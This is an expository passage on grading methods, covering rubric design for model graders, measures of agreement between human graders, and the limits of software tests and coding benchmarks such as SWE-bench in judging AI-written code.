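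### Does a question-specific rubric help a model grader?

Pathak and colleagues compared specific and general rubrics on 230 Java submissions by students. Eighty came from a university exam in object-oriented programming. The other 150 were answers to 25 algorithm problems on a practice website. Each problem had three correct submissions, one wrong, one too slow and one that did not compile. Two final-year students agreed on the human marks.

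The model graders were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded. The study used them in three ways:

- In whole-rubric grading, a model reads the code with the entire rubric and marks every step at once.
- In point-by-point grading, it gets a separate request for each step and answers yes or no.
- In ensemble grading, several models mark the work and the majority decides, with a rounded average if there is no majority.

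On the algorithm problems, the ensemble's marks had a correlation of 0.825 with the human marks when it used specific rubrics and 0.562 when it used a general one. On the object-oriented exam, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.900 with specific rubrics and 0.904 with a general one. Pathak and colleagues think the likely reason is that the ensemble also received a model solution, which students' programs for this exam tended to resemble closely. Solutions to the algorithm problems varied much more. Similarly, a model solution that counts letters is less help in grading a program that sorts.

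The gap on the algorithm problems probably overstates the benefit. The human graders had used the same specific rubrics, which put the general rubric at a disadvantage. For these problems, the ensemble also had an extra step in which GPT-4o identified the path the student had taken, which isn't possible with a general rubric because it has no paths. The 0.825 shows that models can follow a teacher's marking scheme fairly closely, but not whether the scheme rewards sound work.

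A model's marks can also correlate highly with human marks even when the model grades too harshly. If it gives every student ten marks fewer than the human grader does, the correlation is still perfect. Pathak and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called leniency, which expresses each mark as a share of the maximum, subtracts the human mark from the model's, and averages the differences over all submissions. Zero means that the two match on average, and a positive figure means that the model gives higher marks on average.

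On the object-oriented exam, whole-rubric grading with an OpenAI model had a leniency of 0.082, or about three marks too many out of 35. Point-by-point grading had a leniency of −0.329, or 11.5 marks too few. According to Pathak and colleagues, a model that sees only one step applies it strictly and gives no marks unless the code meets it in full. The model was strict even though its instructions told it to be liberal. The human graders were fairly lenient, which widened the gap between their marks and the model's. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it separately.

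The correlation was also lower, at 0.742 against 0.912 for whole-rubric grading, so adding 11.5 marks to everyone's total would not have solved the problem. Pathak and colleagues conclude that a model should see the entire rubric for its marks to resemble a human's. *Autorubric* instead recommends a separate request for each criterion, so that a good impression on one point does not raise the marks on the rest. Both concerns are reasonable, and a teacher can find out which matters more for a particular assignment by marking a few dozen submissions by hand and comparing those marks with the ones each method produces.

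### One number for an explanation of code

Some teachers ask students to explain a program instead of writing one. The student reads a short piece of code and describes in plain English what it does. Researchers have often marked the answers with levels from the SOLO taxonomy (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome), a general scheme for how well a learner connects the parts of a topic. Chen, Azad and colleagues (2020), in *A Validated Scoring Rubric for Explain-in-Plain-English Questions*, began with a four-level version for code:

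- A prestructural answer shows little knowledge of programming or has nothing to do with the question.
- A unistructural answer describes one part of the code.
- A multistructural answer goes through all of it line by line.
- A relational answer states what the code is for.

Describing Submission C as "it sorts both words and compares them" would be a multistructural account, while "it checks whether two words are anagrams" would be a relational one.

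Four levels proved too few to mark reliably, because answers differed in correctness and ambiguity as well as in level of abstraction. Chen and colleagues considered scoring each separately, but decided that this would take too long and that many of the combinations would not matter. For example, a teacher hardly needs to know whether a badly wrong answer is also ambiguous. The researchers instead combined all three into a single scale from 0 to 6. The examples below describe code that subtracts *y* from every element of a list *x*.

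| Score | What the answer shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Correct, clear and high-level | "Decreases every value in x by y" |
| 5 | The same, with faulty English or notation | Writes "every x in the array", although x is the array |
| 4 | Probable understanding, but wording that allows a wrong reading | Puts each result in the "previous position" |
| 3 | Too little information to call right or wrong | Claims that the code decreases the "scale" of x |
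| 2 | Mostly right and high-level, with a clear error | Claims that every element becomes −y |
| 1 | Some understanding, but very low-level or with several errors | Claims that the code subtracts one list from another |
| 0 | Almost no ability to interpret the code | Claims that the code creates a list whose elements are y − 1 |

An answer that fits more than one category gets the mark for the lowest one. A clear error limits an answer to 2, whatever its other strengths, while an answer that a reader could misunderstand can still get 4. A student who explained Submission B as an anagram checker would get 2 at most, even though its author meant it to be one.

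The single number works better for ranking answers than for helping students. A score of 1 may mean that a student described every line accurately but missed the purpose, or that the student guessed the purpose wrongly, and those two students need different teaching. The evidence for ranking is encouraging, since trained raters agreed fairly well and, among 452 students in a data structures course, scores on these questions correlated at 0.555 with marks for writing code.

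### Grading by repair

Another way to mark a faulty program is to fix it and deduct marks according to how much fixing it needed. Program A needs only one misplaced capital letter corrected, so it should lose few marks. Memon and Mohamed (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI for CS1 Code Grading*, had GPT-4 use this method to grade short Java programs, which Gemini Flash 2.0 had written to imitate poor, moderate and good students. GPT-4 corrected each program, classified each fix as minor or major and subtracted marks from a perfect score of 10. Memon and Mohamed compared the results with human tutors' marks and with direct grading, in which GPT-4 applied the rubric to the uncorrected code.

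| Average mark out of 10 | Poor | Moderate | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 2.27 | 5.68 | 7.83 |
| Direct grading | 3.20 | 6.12 | 7.54 |
| Grading by repair | 4.25 | 6.73 | 8.99 |

Grading by repair was too generous at every level, most of all for poor work. By Memon and Mohamed's own averages, direct grading was closer to the tutors at every level, although they conclude that repair comes close on moderate and good programs and often catches logical errors better. When they expanded the rubric to 100 points, repair became even more generous. The programs were short and artificial and GPT-4 is an old model, so the size of the gap may be different today.

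There is a more basic reason to doubt the method, which is that a small edit can replace the whole idea. In Python, the central lines of B and C could look like this:

```python
sum(map(ord, s)) == sum(map(ord, t))   # Submission B
sorted(s) == sorted(t)                 # Submission C
```

Turning B into C takes one short change on each side of the equals signs. A grader who counts edits will see two small fixes, but the student would have to learn why equal sums don't guarantee equal letters. Classifying fixes as minor or major helps only if the grader recognises these as major, which takes the same judgement about the method that a gated rubric requires. Repair is more useful for showing a student what to change than for deciding how many marks to deduct.

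### Putting understanding first

In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026) ranked their marking criteria by importance. They tested nine models on material from a second-year McGill University course in OCaml, a language that builds programs mainly out of functions. Each answer to 50 conceptual questions could earn up to four points each for understanding of the problem, strategy and communication. Understanding comes first because, they argue, an answer without it cannot have a meaningful strategy, and a weak strategy undermines the communication. The ranking is meant to stop a fluent explanation from making up for a mistaken idea.

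OpenAI's o3-mini did best, reaching the top level on 80.0% of answers, while GPT-4o reached it on 58.4%. These are early-2025 models, and the marking scheme will stay interesting longer than the scores. Clarity also affected whether an answer reached the top level. When a question asked for a tail-recursive function (one whose recursive call is its last step), some models added a second version that wasn't tail-recursive and a long general explanation. Zhang and colleagues placed those answers one level below the top, even though they included the requested function.

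Programming tasks were graded on correctness, then algorithm design, then readability, and correctness meant compiling and passing tests. Code that did not compile got zero regardless of its design, as happened with 67.9% of the code from the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B. Submission A would also get zero, while B would get full points for correctness if the tests missed its flaw. Zhang and colleagues equate correctness with understanding of the problem, but their first check on code measures surface correctness, so a submission with a sound method can get zero before anyone looks at the method.

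Once work passes the gate, its grade is the average of the three criteria, so a high score on one can still make up for a low score on another. Under the rubric's wording, tidy code that passes every test but uses an inappropriate technique could score 4, 1 and 4, and the average of 3 would make it "proficient". The ranking of the criteria has its full effect only when work fails the first criterion completely.

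### Does partial credit reward fragments?

Partial credit may also teach students the wrong idea of what a correct program is. In a study described in *So My Program Doesn't Run!* (Ben-David Kolikant, 2009), 159 high-school students judged two correct algorithms and four faulty ones. They recognised the errors but rarely called an algorithm incorrect. If some of its operations were right, they considered it "partially correct", as if correctness were the sum of the correct parts. In earlier experiments, students called faulty programs relatively correct because they worked for many inputs, which is closer to grading by the share of tests passed.

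Ben-David Kolikant suggests that schools encourage the belief by grading a program by adding up points for its separate parts. The study did not compare students graded in different ways, so this is an interpretation rather than a measured effect. An additive rubric works in a similar way. One part of the object-oriented exam in Pathak and colleagues' study has nine marks for reading cricket players from a file, one for each step, such as opening the file, splitting each line, adding the player to a list and closing the file. A program that did everything except add the players to the list would return an empty list from every file and still earn at least seven of the nine marks. A mathematical proof whose central step fails can earn marks in the same way.

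Gating responds to this objection by allowing partial credit without counting the fragments as a solution. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, sorts its criteria into three tiers, and failing a mandatory criterion marks an answer as unreliable whatever else it does well. Its rules also limit the credit for fragments. At most one criterion may cover points that any model would pick up from the supplied files, and the criteria must require an explanation of why something is so, not just the observation that it is. *SoK* (2026), on grading law exams, adds that examiners should define the most serious errors in advance and judge a follow-on error against the candidate's own earlier decision, so that candidates do not lose marks twice for one mistake.

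However, a zero from a gate is poor feedback. Whoever wrote B would learn more from being told that going through both words was right but comparing sums was not. Teachers can give both the zero and this feedback by reporting the marks for each step as comments and applying the gate only to the grade. Whether that would change students' idea of correctness is an open question.

It would also help to test a rubric before using it. Vrdoljak and colleagues require their graders to give the author's own solution full marks and unchanged code none. For nearly half of the tasks, they also add alternative solutions that must pass, cheating ones that must fail or lazy ones that must score low. A teacher could test a rubric on the four anagram programs in the same way. If it does not score A and C well above B and D, it needs rewriting before the teacher uses it on students' work.

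## How far human graders agree

Someone who writes a rubric may rank the four anagram programs correctly with it, but another grader using the same rubric may rank them differently. Large courses divide the marking among many assistants, and researchers who test model graders usually treat human marks as the right answer. Both practices assume that another competent person would have given roughly the same marks.

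### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement, the share of submissions to which two graders give the same mark, is the simplest measure, but it does not account for agreement by chance. Suppose two graders each pass or fail the same 100 submissions. Both pass 80, both fail 5, the first alone passes 10, and the second alone passes 5, so they agree on 85%. The first passes 90% of the submissions and the second 85%. If they gave marks at random at those rates, both would pass 76.5% of submissions (0.90 × 0.85) and both would fail 1.5% (0.10 × 0.15), so they would agree on 78%.

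Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *P*ₒ for the observed agreement and *P*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32.

The graders achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. They agreed on only five of the 20 submissions that at least one of them failed, which explains the low figure.

Kappa also depends on the mix of work. If the two graders' disagreements again split 10 and 5, but both pass 45 submissions and both fail 40, they still agree on 85%. Chance agreement is now 50%, and kappa rises to 0.70. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, by Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, gives an extreme example in which two raters differ on only four of 1,000 essays, yet a version of kappa is about 0.49 because nearly every essay got a 9. The essays in such a set vary too little to show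 whether the raters can tell good essays from bad ones, so a low kappa doesn't mean the raters are careless.

Quadratic weighted kappa is the usual measure of agreement in research on automated essay scoring. Plain kappa treats a disagreement between A and A− as being as serious as one between A and F. The weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale with *n* levels, the credit for marks *i* and *j* is 1 − ((*i* − *j*) ÷ (*n* − 1))². On a five-level scale, the credit is 0.94 for neighbouring marks and 0 for marks at opposite ends.

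A drawback of weighted kappa is that it is sensitive to the range of marks. If one rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 2, 1 and 3, weighted kappa is 0.50. If both give the last essay a 4 instead, it rises to 0.79, although they disagree as much as before. Doewes and colleagues also compared automated scorers with two human raters, whose marks they either averaged or added. On one essay question, weighted kappa was 0.675 with averages and 0.702 with sums. A common rule accepts a scorer at 0.70, so the scorer would pass only with sums. Albatarni and Elsayed, in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, likewise found that the size of the dataset, its balance and its score range can make the measure unstable or misleading.

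Cohen's kappa compares only two graders at a time, but Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, even when some marks are missing, and can account for the distance between marks. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff regards values above 0.8 as acceptable and values from 0.667 to 0.8 as good enough only for tentative conclusions. Like kappa, and for the same reason, alpha falls when most of the work gets similar marks.

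The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, suits numerical marks. It splits the variance of the marks into parts due to differences between submissions (*S*), differences in graders' harshness (*G*), and everything else (*E*). The absolute-agreement version is *S* ÷ (*S* + *G* + *E*). The consistency version leaves out *G*, so uniform harshness doesn't lower it. If one grader always gives ten marks fewer than another, and each grader's marks have a standard deviation of 15, the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.82. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a gap between them indicates a systematic difference between graders. Consistency is enough for choosing the ten best projects, but applying a pass mark of 50 requires absolute agreement.

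### New graders with a shared rubric

In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) paid 28 students at King's College London, from third-year undergraduates to PhD students, to mark first-year Java projects. Many universities rely on this kind of marking. All the graders were proficient in Java, but 21 had never marked before. Each of the seven groups of four marked a different set of 40 submissions, in two batches.

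In the projects, students extended a predator-prey simulation and could choose their own species and extra features. Graders received the course's real rubric and gave separate letter grades for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation, on a 14-step scale from F to A++. The second batch repeated one submission from the first to check whether each grader graded the same work consistently.

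| Criterion | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 | Average change when marking the duplicate (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.220 | 0.629 | 1.79 |
| Elegance | 0.099 | 0.592 | 1.25 |
| Readability | 0.046 | 0.638 | 1.36 |
| Documentation | 0.055 | 0.596 | 1.57 |

No group reached an alpha of 0.667 on any criterion. The low values partly reflect generous marking, since only about a tenth of the submissions got less than a B−. Agreement is much higher when measured with Gwet's AC2, which is designed to hold up better when one mark dominates. Readability scores slightly above correctness on AC2 but lowest of the four criteria on alpha. The study therefore does not establish which criterion graders agree on most, but average agreement is below 0.667 for all four on both measures.

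Even in the group with the highest agreement, one submission got a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. It completed the basic tasks and some of the optional ones, but opened three windows, one of which did nothing visible. Two graders penalised this heavily, while the other two gave more weight to the features that worked.

Of the 28 graders, 22 did not notice the duplicate, and 21 of those 22 changed at least one of their four grades the second time. Yet 24 of the 28 said afterwards that they had marked consistently. A single duplicate is weak evidence about any one grader, but 21 out of 22 is too many to attribute to a few careless people.

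### Trained raters on a narrower task

Chen and colleagues got far better agreement with their 0-to-6 scale for grading plain-English explanations of code. Their median alpha over 52 questions was 0.775. Alpha exceeded 0.8 on 22 questions, was between 0.667 and 0.8 on 15, and was below 0.667 on the other 15.

Their task was much narrower than that of the King's College graders, who had to judge a whole project with many possible designs. A rater read only a short explanation of a small piece of code. The raters' scale was also more explicit than the Java rubric, which gave a D to a program that worked incorrectly on "some" inputs and a C to one that worked correctly on "the majority". A program that fails on a tenth of its inputs fits both descriptions.

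The raters had also practised together. They began with two or three sample answers at each level and asked questions about them. They then scored a dozen answers that the trainers had already scored, received feedback, and repeated the exercise with a new set. The King's College graders received only written instructions. Because the task, the scale and the training all differed, we cannot tell from these two studies how much training contributed. Experience does not seem to replace training. Messer and colleagues found that graders with a year's experience agreed with one another no better than beginners, although graders with more experience tended to change their marks less when they graded the duplicate.

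Trained raters also disagreed in some cases. One of the 52 questions had a negative alpha, which means less agreement than chance would produce. The code in that question printed each number in a list on its own line. When an explanation didn't mention the separate lines, one rater usually gave it 3 and the other 6. Both were following the scale, which didn't specify whether that detail mattered. On another question, the raters disagreed no more than usual, but alpha was lower because the scores varied so little, with 97% of the answers getting 4, 5 or 6.

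### What graders disagree about

Albluwi (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Differences Between Graders*, asked instructors and teaching assistants to score code resembling students' exam answers. Some solutions were very good in one instructor's opinion and very bad in another's, even when the programs were simple and the graders worked at the same institution. Albluwi identifies four likely sources of disagreement:

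- how much syntax should count in a first course
- how serious a given logic error is, for which no objective measure exists
- how graders construct their rubrics
- how graders use their own judgement when marking.

The anagram programs could easily provoke the first two. Graders who insist on working code will fail Submission A, while others will give it nearly full marks. Some will see B's use of sums as almost right and others as a failure to solve the problem.

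Graders in the King's College study also disagreed about syntax. One submission got an A+, an A and two Fs for correctness, and both Fs were for failing to compile. The researchers had accidentally copied extra files into some submissions while removing students' names. They told graders to delete those files and mark the work again, but some may not have.

Albluwi also found that some graders give marks that differ from what they think the work deserves.

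The clearest example of graders disagreeing about what to value comes from a physics study. For *Grading student problem solutions*, Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004) interviewed 30 physics instructors in Minnesota and had them give marks out of 10 to two students' solutions to the same exam problem. Both solutions reached the correct answer. One student explained the reasoning in detail but made two mistakes that cancelled out. The other wrote down a few equations, with nothing clearly wrong and no explanation. Twelve instructors gave the explained solution the higher mark, 13 preferred the unexplained one, and five scored them equally.

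The researchers had marked the mistakes with boxed comments, so overlooked errors do not explain why the instructors disagreed. Interviews with the six who taught at a research university suggest an explanation.

| Instructor | Explained, with cancelling mistakes | Correct answer, unexplained | Who must prove the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4 | Student |
| 2 | 9.5 | 10 | Instructor |
| 3 | 6.8 | 9.2 | Instructor |
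| 4 | 10 | 7 | Instructor |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 | Instructor |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | Instructor |

All six instructors were reluctant to take marks off work that might be right, and most also wanted to see reasoning. According to Henderson and colleagues, the instructors resolved this conflict by choosing where to place the burden of proof. Instructor 1 gave credit only for understanding the student had demonstrated. The other five took marks off only when they had evidence of a mistake or of a failure to follow directions. Instructor 5 gave the unexplained solution full marks because it contained nothing wrong.

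Students can lose marks for showing their work, since an explanation gives the grader something to object to. Almost all the instructors said they told students to explain their reasoning, but 13 of the 30 gave a higher mark to the student who hadn't. AQA's rule for correct answers without working generally puts the burden of proof on the examiner. That makes marking more consistent, but a student with an unsound method can benefit by not showing it.

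### Noise that averages out, and disagreement that doesn't

Some grading errors are random. A tired grader misses a bug, or gives a B to work that would have got a B+ the day before. *SimGrade* (Johnson-Yu, Bowman and colleagues, 2021) measured such errors on four exams in an introductory Python course with 199 graders. The marking software gave graders some answers that senior teaching assistants had already marked. The graders' marks typically differed from the senior assistants' marks by about 7.5 percentage points per problem (the root-mean-square error), and were about as likely to be too high as too low.

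Averaging several graders' scores reduces this kind of error. If graders err independently, the typical error of the average of *n* scores is one grader's typical error divided by √*n*. An error of 7.5 points would fall to 5.3 with two graders and 3.75 with four.

Averaging graders' marks does not settle what deserves credit, so somebody has to choose a marking policy and write it into the rubric. The six physics instructors' marks average 8.05 for the explained solution and 8.2 for the unexplained one, but only instructor 6 gave the two solutions the same mark. A larger panel would produce a steadier average, but it would still blend two marking policies and would shift if the department hired more people who thought like instructor 1.

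Asking graders why they differed helps distinguish the two problems. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants often disagreed because one of them had missed an error. Pointing out the error should usually settle these disagreements. When a language model disagreed with the assistants, it had often found the same mistake but judged it more harshly, or required steps that the course allowed students to skip. More careful reading will not resolve differences like these. Having graders mark the same work again also helps, because noise varies from one marking to the next, while a grader's policy tends to shift their marks in the same direction each time.

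### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Georgia Tech's *Research Explores Fair Grading in Large CS Classes* describes a workshop that taught teaching assistants to use rubrics, and Messer and colleagues report that the assistants' marks varied less afterwards. They also cite a review of 75 studies by Jönsson and Svingby, which found that rubrics can make marking more reliable if they list separate criteria, fit the topic and come with examples or training. However, marks that vary less are not necessarily more accurate, because a workshop could also teach everyone to make the same mistake.

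Another option is to have each grader mark one question for the whole class, so that a harsh grader affects every student rather than only those in one pile. Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Reliability of Grading Written-Response Coding Questions*, did this in a large introductory course, with two graders marking each question and adjudication when their marks differed by more than 20%. Agreement, measured by the ICC, was poor on two questions, so the team clarified the rubric and had the answers marked again.

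Agreement then ranged from 0.892 to 0.967 across the questions, or from 0.831 to 0.875 without the zero scores. Graders can easily agree that an empty answer earns nothing, and a group of zeros widens the spread of marks, which raises the ICC. The lower range is therefore a better measure of agreement on work that needs judgement, and it is still high. Using the ICC to find unclear questions is probably the most useful part of the procedure, because a clearer rubric can reduce both noise and disagreement over credit.

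Chen and colleagues were stricter and sent every mismatch to a third rater, who either set the final score or called for a discussion among all three. Under both procedures, if two graders make the same mistake, their marks match and nobody reviews them.

A grader who thinks an answer deserves 2 marks may tick whichever boxes add up to 2. Hiding the value of each criterion is meant to prevent this. Moons and Vandervieren tested it in *Blind versus visible checkbox grading*, where ten assessors each marked the same 30 students' mathematics exams for the Flemish Exam Commission. The assessors ticked prepared comments, and software added up the marks. Half the assessors could see the marks only on the odd-numbered questions, and the other half only on the even-numbered ones.

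Hiding the marks improved agreement significantly on three of the ten questions and reduced it on one. Over the whole exam, a form of kappa for many graders was 0.722 with hidden marks and 0.698 with visible ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Moons and Vandervieren suggest that hiding marks helps when a scheme is strict. They think visible marks help graders notice that they have treated similar answers differently when a scheme is complicated.

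Marking similar answers one after another might reduce noise too. Johnson-Yu and colleagues found that graders were more accurate when one of the previous three answers resembled the current one. In a simulation, grouping and ordering answers by similarity cut the average error from 10.2% to 2.7%. The simulation assumed that similarity itself caused the greater accuracy, so the benefit could well be smaller with real graders.

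### Scoring a model grader against human marks

Researchers often treat agreement between humans as the most a model grader could achieve. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls it the practical ceiling for subjective rubrics, because nobody could reasonably expect a model to agree with raters more than they agree with each other. But the study compares its model with the consensus of three raters, which contains less noise than any single rater's marks.

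Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives the highest correlation a grader can be expected to reach with the average of two human marks. Suppose each human mark is a true score plus an independent error. Let *V* be the variance of the true scores and *N* the variance of one rater's errors. The correlation between two equally noisy raters is *V* ÷ (*V* + *N*). Averaging their marks halves the error variance, so the reliability of the average is *V* ÷ (*V* + *N*/2). A grader that always gave the true score would correlate with that average at the square root of this reliability.

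If two raters correlate at 0.50, then *V* equals *N*, the average of their marks has a reliability of 0.67, and the ceiling for a perfect grader is 0.82. A grader as noisy as one human would reach 0.58. Uto found almost the same figures in a collection of essays by English learners, where weighted kappa between the human raters averaged 0.50 and the estimated ceilings were 0.82 for a perfect grader and 0.58 for a human-like one. A specialised scoring model reached 0.685, although on a somewhat different selection of the essays. It agreed with the averaged marks better than a typical human would, but less well than a perfect grader could.

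The calculation also shows why very noisy marks are a poor test of a model. If one grader's reliability were 0.2, roughly the alpha for correctness at King's College, a perfect grader's marks would have a correlation of only 0.45 with that person's marks and 0.71 with the average of four such graders. A model with a correlation of 0.45 might therefore be perfect or mediocre, and one grader's marks would not be enough to tell which. The same difficulty arises when experts disagree about proofs or research proposals.

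Messer and colleagues find it unconvincing to argue that a model is good enough if its marks fall within the wide range of human marks. They want teachers to improve human marking instead of using its weakness to justify a low standard for models. That seems right, since a student who gets an unfair mark gains nothing from knowing that a human might have given it too.

In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), two instructors each graded five students' answers to 26 homework questions, and their scores agreed with a kappa of 0.77. A model agreed with each instructor at least as well as the instructors agreed with each other. The 130 scores came from only five students, so they are much weaker evidence than scores for 130 submissions from different students would be.

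Like Pathak and colleagues' point-by-point grader, newer models can rank work much as humans do but mark it far more harshly. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven models with teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation with the assistants, 0.74, but its totals averaged 41 points lower out of 100. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 6 points lower, with a correlation of 0.46. A teacher who used Opus 5.5's grades unadjusted would fail many students whom the assistants had passed. The models used a slightly modified rubric and did not have the results of running the code, which may explain part of the gap.

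Correcting the average does not help when humans disagree about grading principles. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can have more than one correct rating because of such disagreement. On the physics solutions, a model that put the burden of proof on the student would agree with instructor 1 but look inaccurate to instructor 5. An evaluator could instead state a grading policy in the model's instructions and compare the model with graders who follow the same policy.

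### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Two graders who judge the anagram programs only by the three sample tests will have a kappa of 1, although neither has considered whether any method is sound. Uto's ceiling doesn't correct for this, because Uto's true score is the average mark that a whole population of raters would give, which includes any preference they all share. A model grader that had learned the same preference would score well.

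The Flemish exam shows how a marking scheme can produce this kind of agreement. On one of the three questions where hiding the marks helped, assessors could tick a box only if the explanation contained every word on a list. Assessors who could see the marks sometimes accepted a roughly correct explanation that lacked some of the words, while those who could not see them nearly always followed the rule. Kappa rose from 0.42 to 0.52 when the marks were hidden, apparently because more assessors checked for the words and fewer judged the explanation.

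Graders also agree most easily when surface features settle the grade. In the King's College group that agreed best on correctness, all four graders agreed completely on only two submissions, both of which got an F. One contained no student code, and the other did not compile, or crashed once a grader got it to compile. Graders who practise together can also develop shared habits that aren't in the rubric. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), human raters who had calibrated their marking gave the same score about 80% of the time, while a model with the same rubric but no calibration matched them about 70% of the time. The calibrated raters may have understood the criteria better, or they may have settled on conventions that the model was not given.

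An overall agreement figure can hide the problem even when one of the graders is careful. Of 100 hypothetical programs, 60 are sound and pass their tests, 30 are unsound and fail, eight are unsound but pass, like B, and two are sound but fail, like A. A grader who looks only at test results agrees with a careful grader on 90 of them but is wrong about the ten whose results are misleading. Kappa is still 0.78, about as high as the agreement between the two instructors in *Beyond Unit Tests*. To test whether graders are judging soundness, researchers have to include enough programs like A and B and report agreement on them separately.

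## What software tests accept and reject

Software tests avoid most of the disagreement between human graders because the same tests nearly always give the same result on the same code. The results still depend on the judgement of whoever wrote the tests, who chose which inputs to try and which outputs to accept, often with one solution in mind. The autograder applies those choices to every submission.

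### From code to pass or fail

An autograder for the anagram exercise compiles the program, runs it on each stored pair of words and compares the result with the stored answer. It then reports the share of tests passed or, under a stricter rule, passes the program only if every test succeeds.

Researchers grade coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands, in much the same way. The best-known benchmark for them is SWE-bench, released in 2023, which takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works:

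1. Each task starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers have already resolved. The benchmark restores the code to its state before the fix.
2. The agent gets the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests, and edits the code.
3. The grader runs tests that failed on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed.
4. It also runs regression tests, which passed both before and after the original fix, to see whether the agent has broken anything else.
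5. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

The tests in step 3 come from the change that originally fixed the issue. The developers who wrote them wanted to check that change and had no reason to allow for other fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks for unfair tests and unclear descriptions, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

A grader like this can accept unsound work because the tests check too little, or reject sound work because the tests require something that the task doesn't, such as a particular function name. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of error a false positive and the second a false negative.

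SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, has examples of both. In one task, a web forum should let users register with an invitation and no email address. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit posted on the forum LessWrong, both tests supply an email address, so a program that still required one could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that specifies one space where the hidden test requires two. The LessWrong audit also found a project whose developers had once implemented "is not one of" as if it meant "is one of". The benchmark uses their tests from that time, so an agent has to repeat the mistake to pass.

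### Would the maintainers accept it?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The changes addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

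The maintainers accepted each change or requested revisions, as in an ordinary review, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, but they knew the changes had passed an automated grader. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI changes.

To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with changes worth merging on 34% of the issues scores 50%. On this scale, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

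METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Its averages imply that maintainers rejected about 60% of these changes, or about 40% after the adjustment for human changes.

The 68% is the least certain number in the calculation. It is based on only 47 changes, so sampling error alone makes anything from about 55% to 81% plausible, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest, but pytest had a single reviewer, so it is unclear how much of its gap is due to that person. METR found only weak evidence that the gap is growing.

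METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at such tasks half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length.

### Which rejections concern soundness

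For each rejected change, the maintainers gave a main reason:

- The change did not fix the issue properly or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code in the project.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

Only the first two reasons for rejection are clearly about soundness. A maintainer may also reject a clumsy change that solves the whole problem. In an earlier comparison, METR (2025) counted missing documentation as a reason not to merge. In the 2026 study, the reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing changes. Claude Opus 4 was hardly more successful with maintainers than 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were now only of quality. The improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was also mostly in quality, and GPT-5 was substantially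 weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. The rejection rate therefore can't be used to estimate how much passing work was unsound.

Sometimes it is hard to tell which kind of fault a reviewer has found. Lu and colleagues describe a task that asked for a new function to print every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. Users would see the same text, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line. This solution scores zero on the benchmark. The score is severe but defensible, since the task was to route all warnings through one place, and no test of the output would have found the problem.

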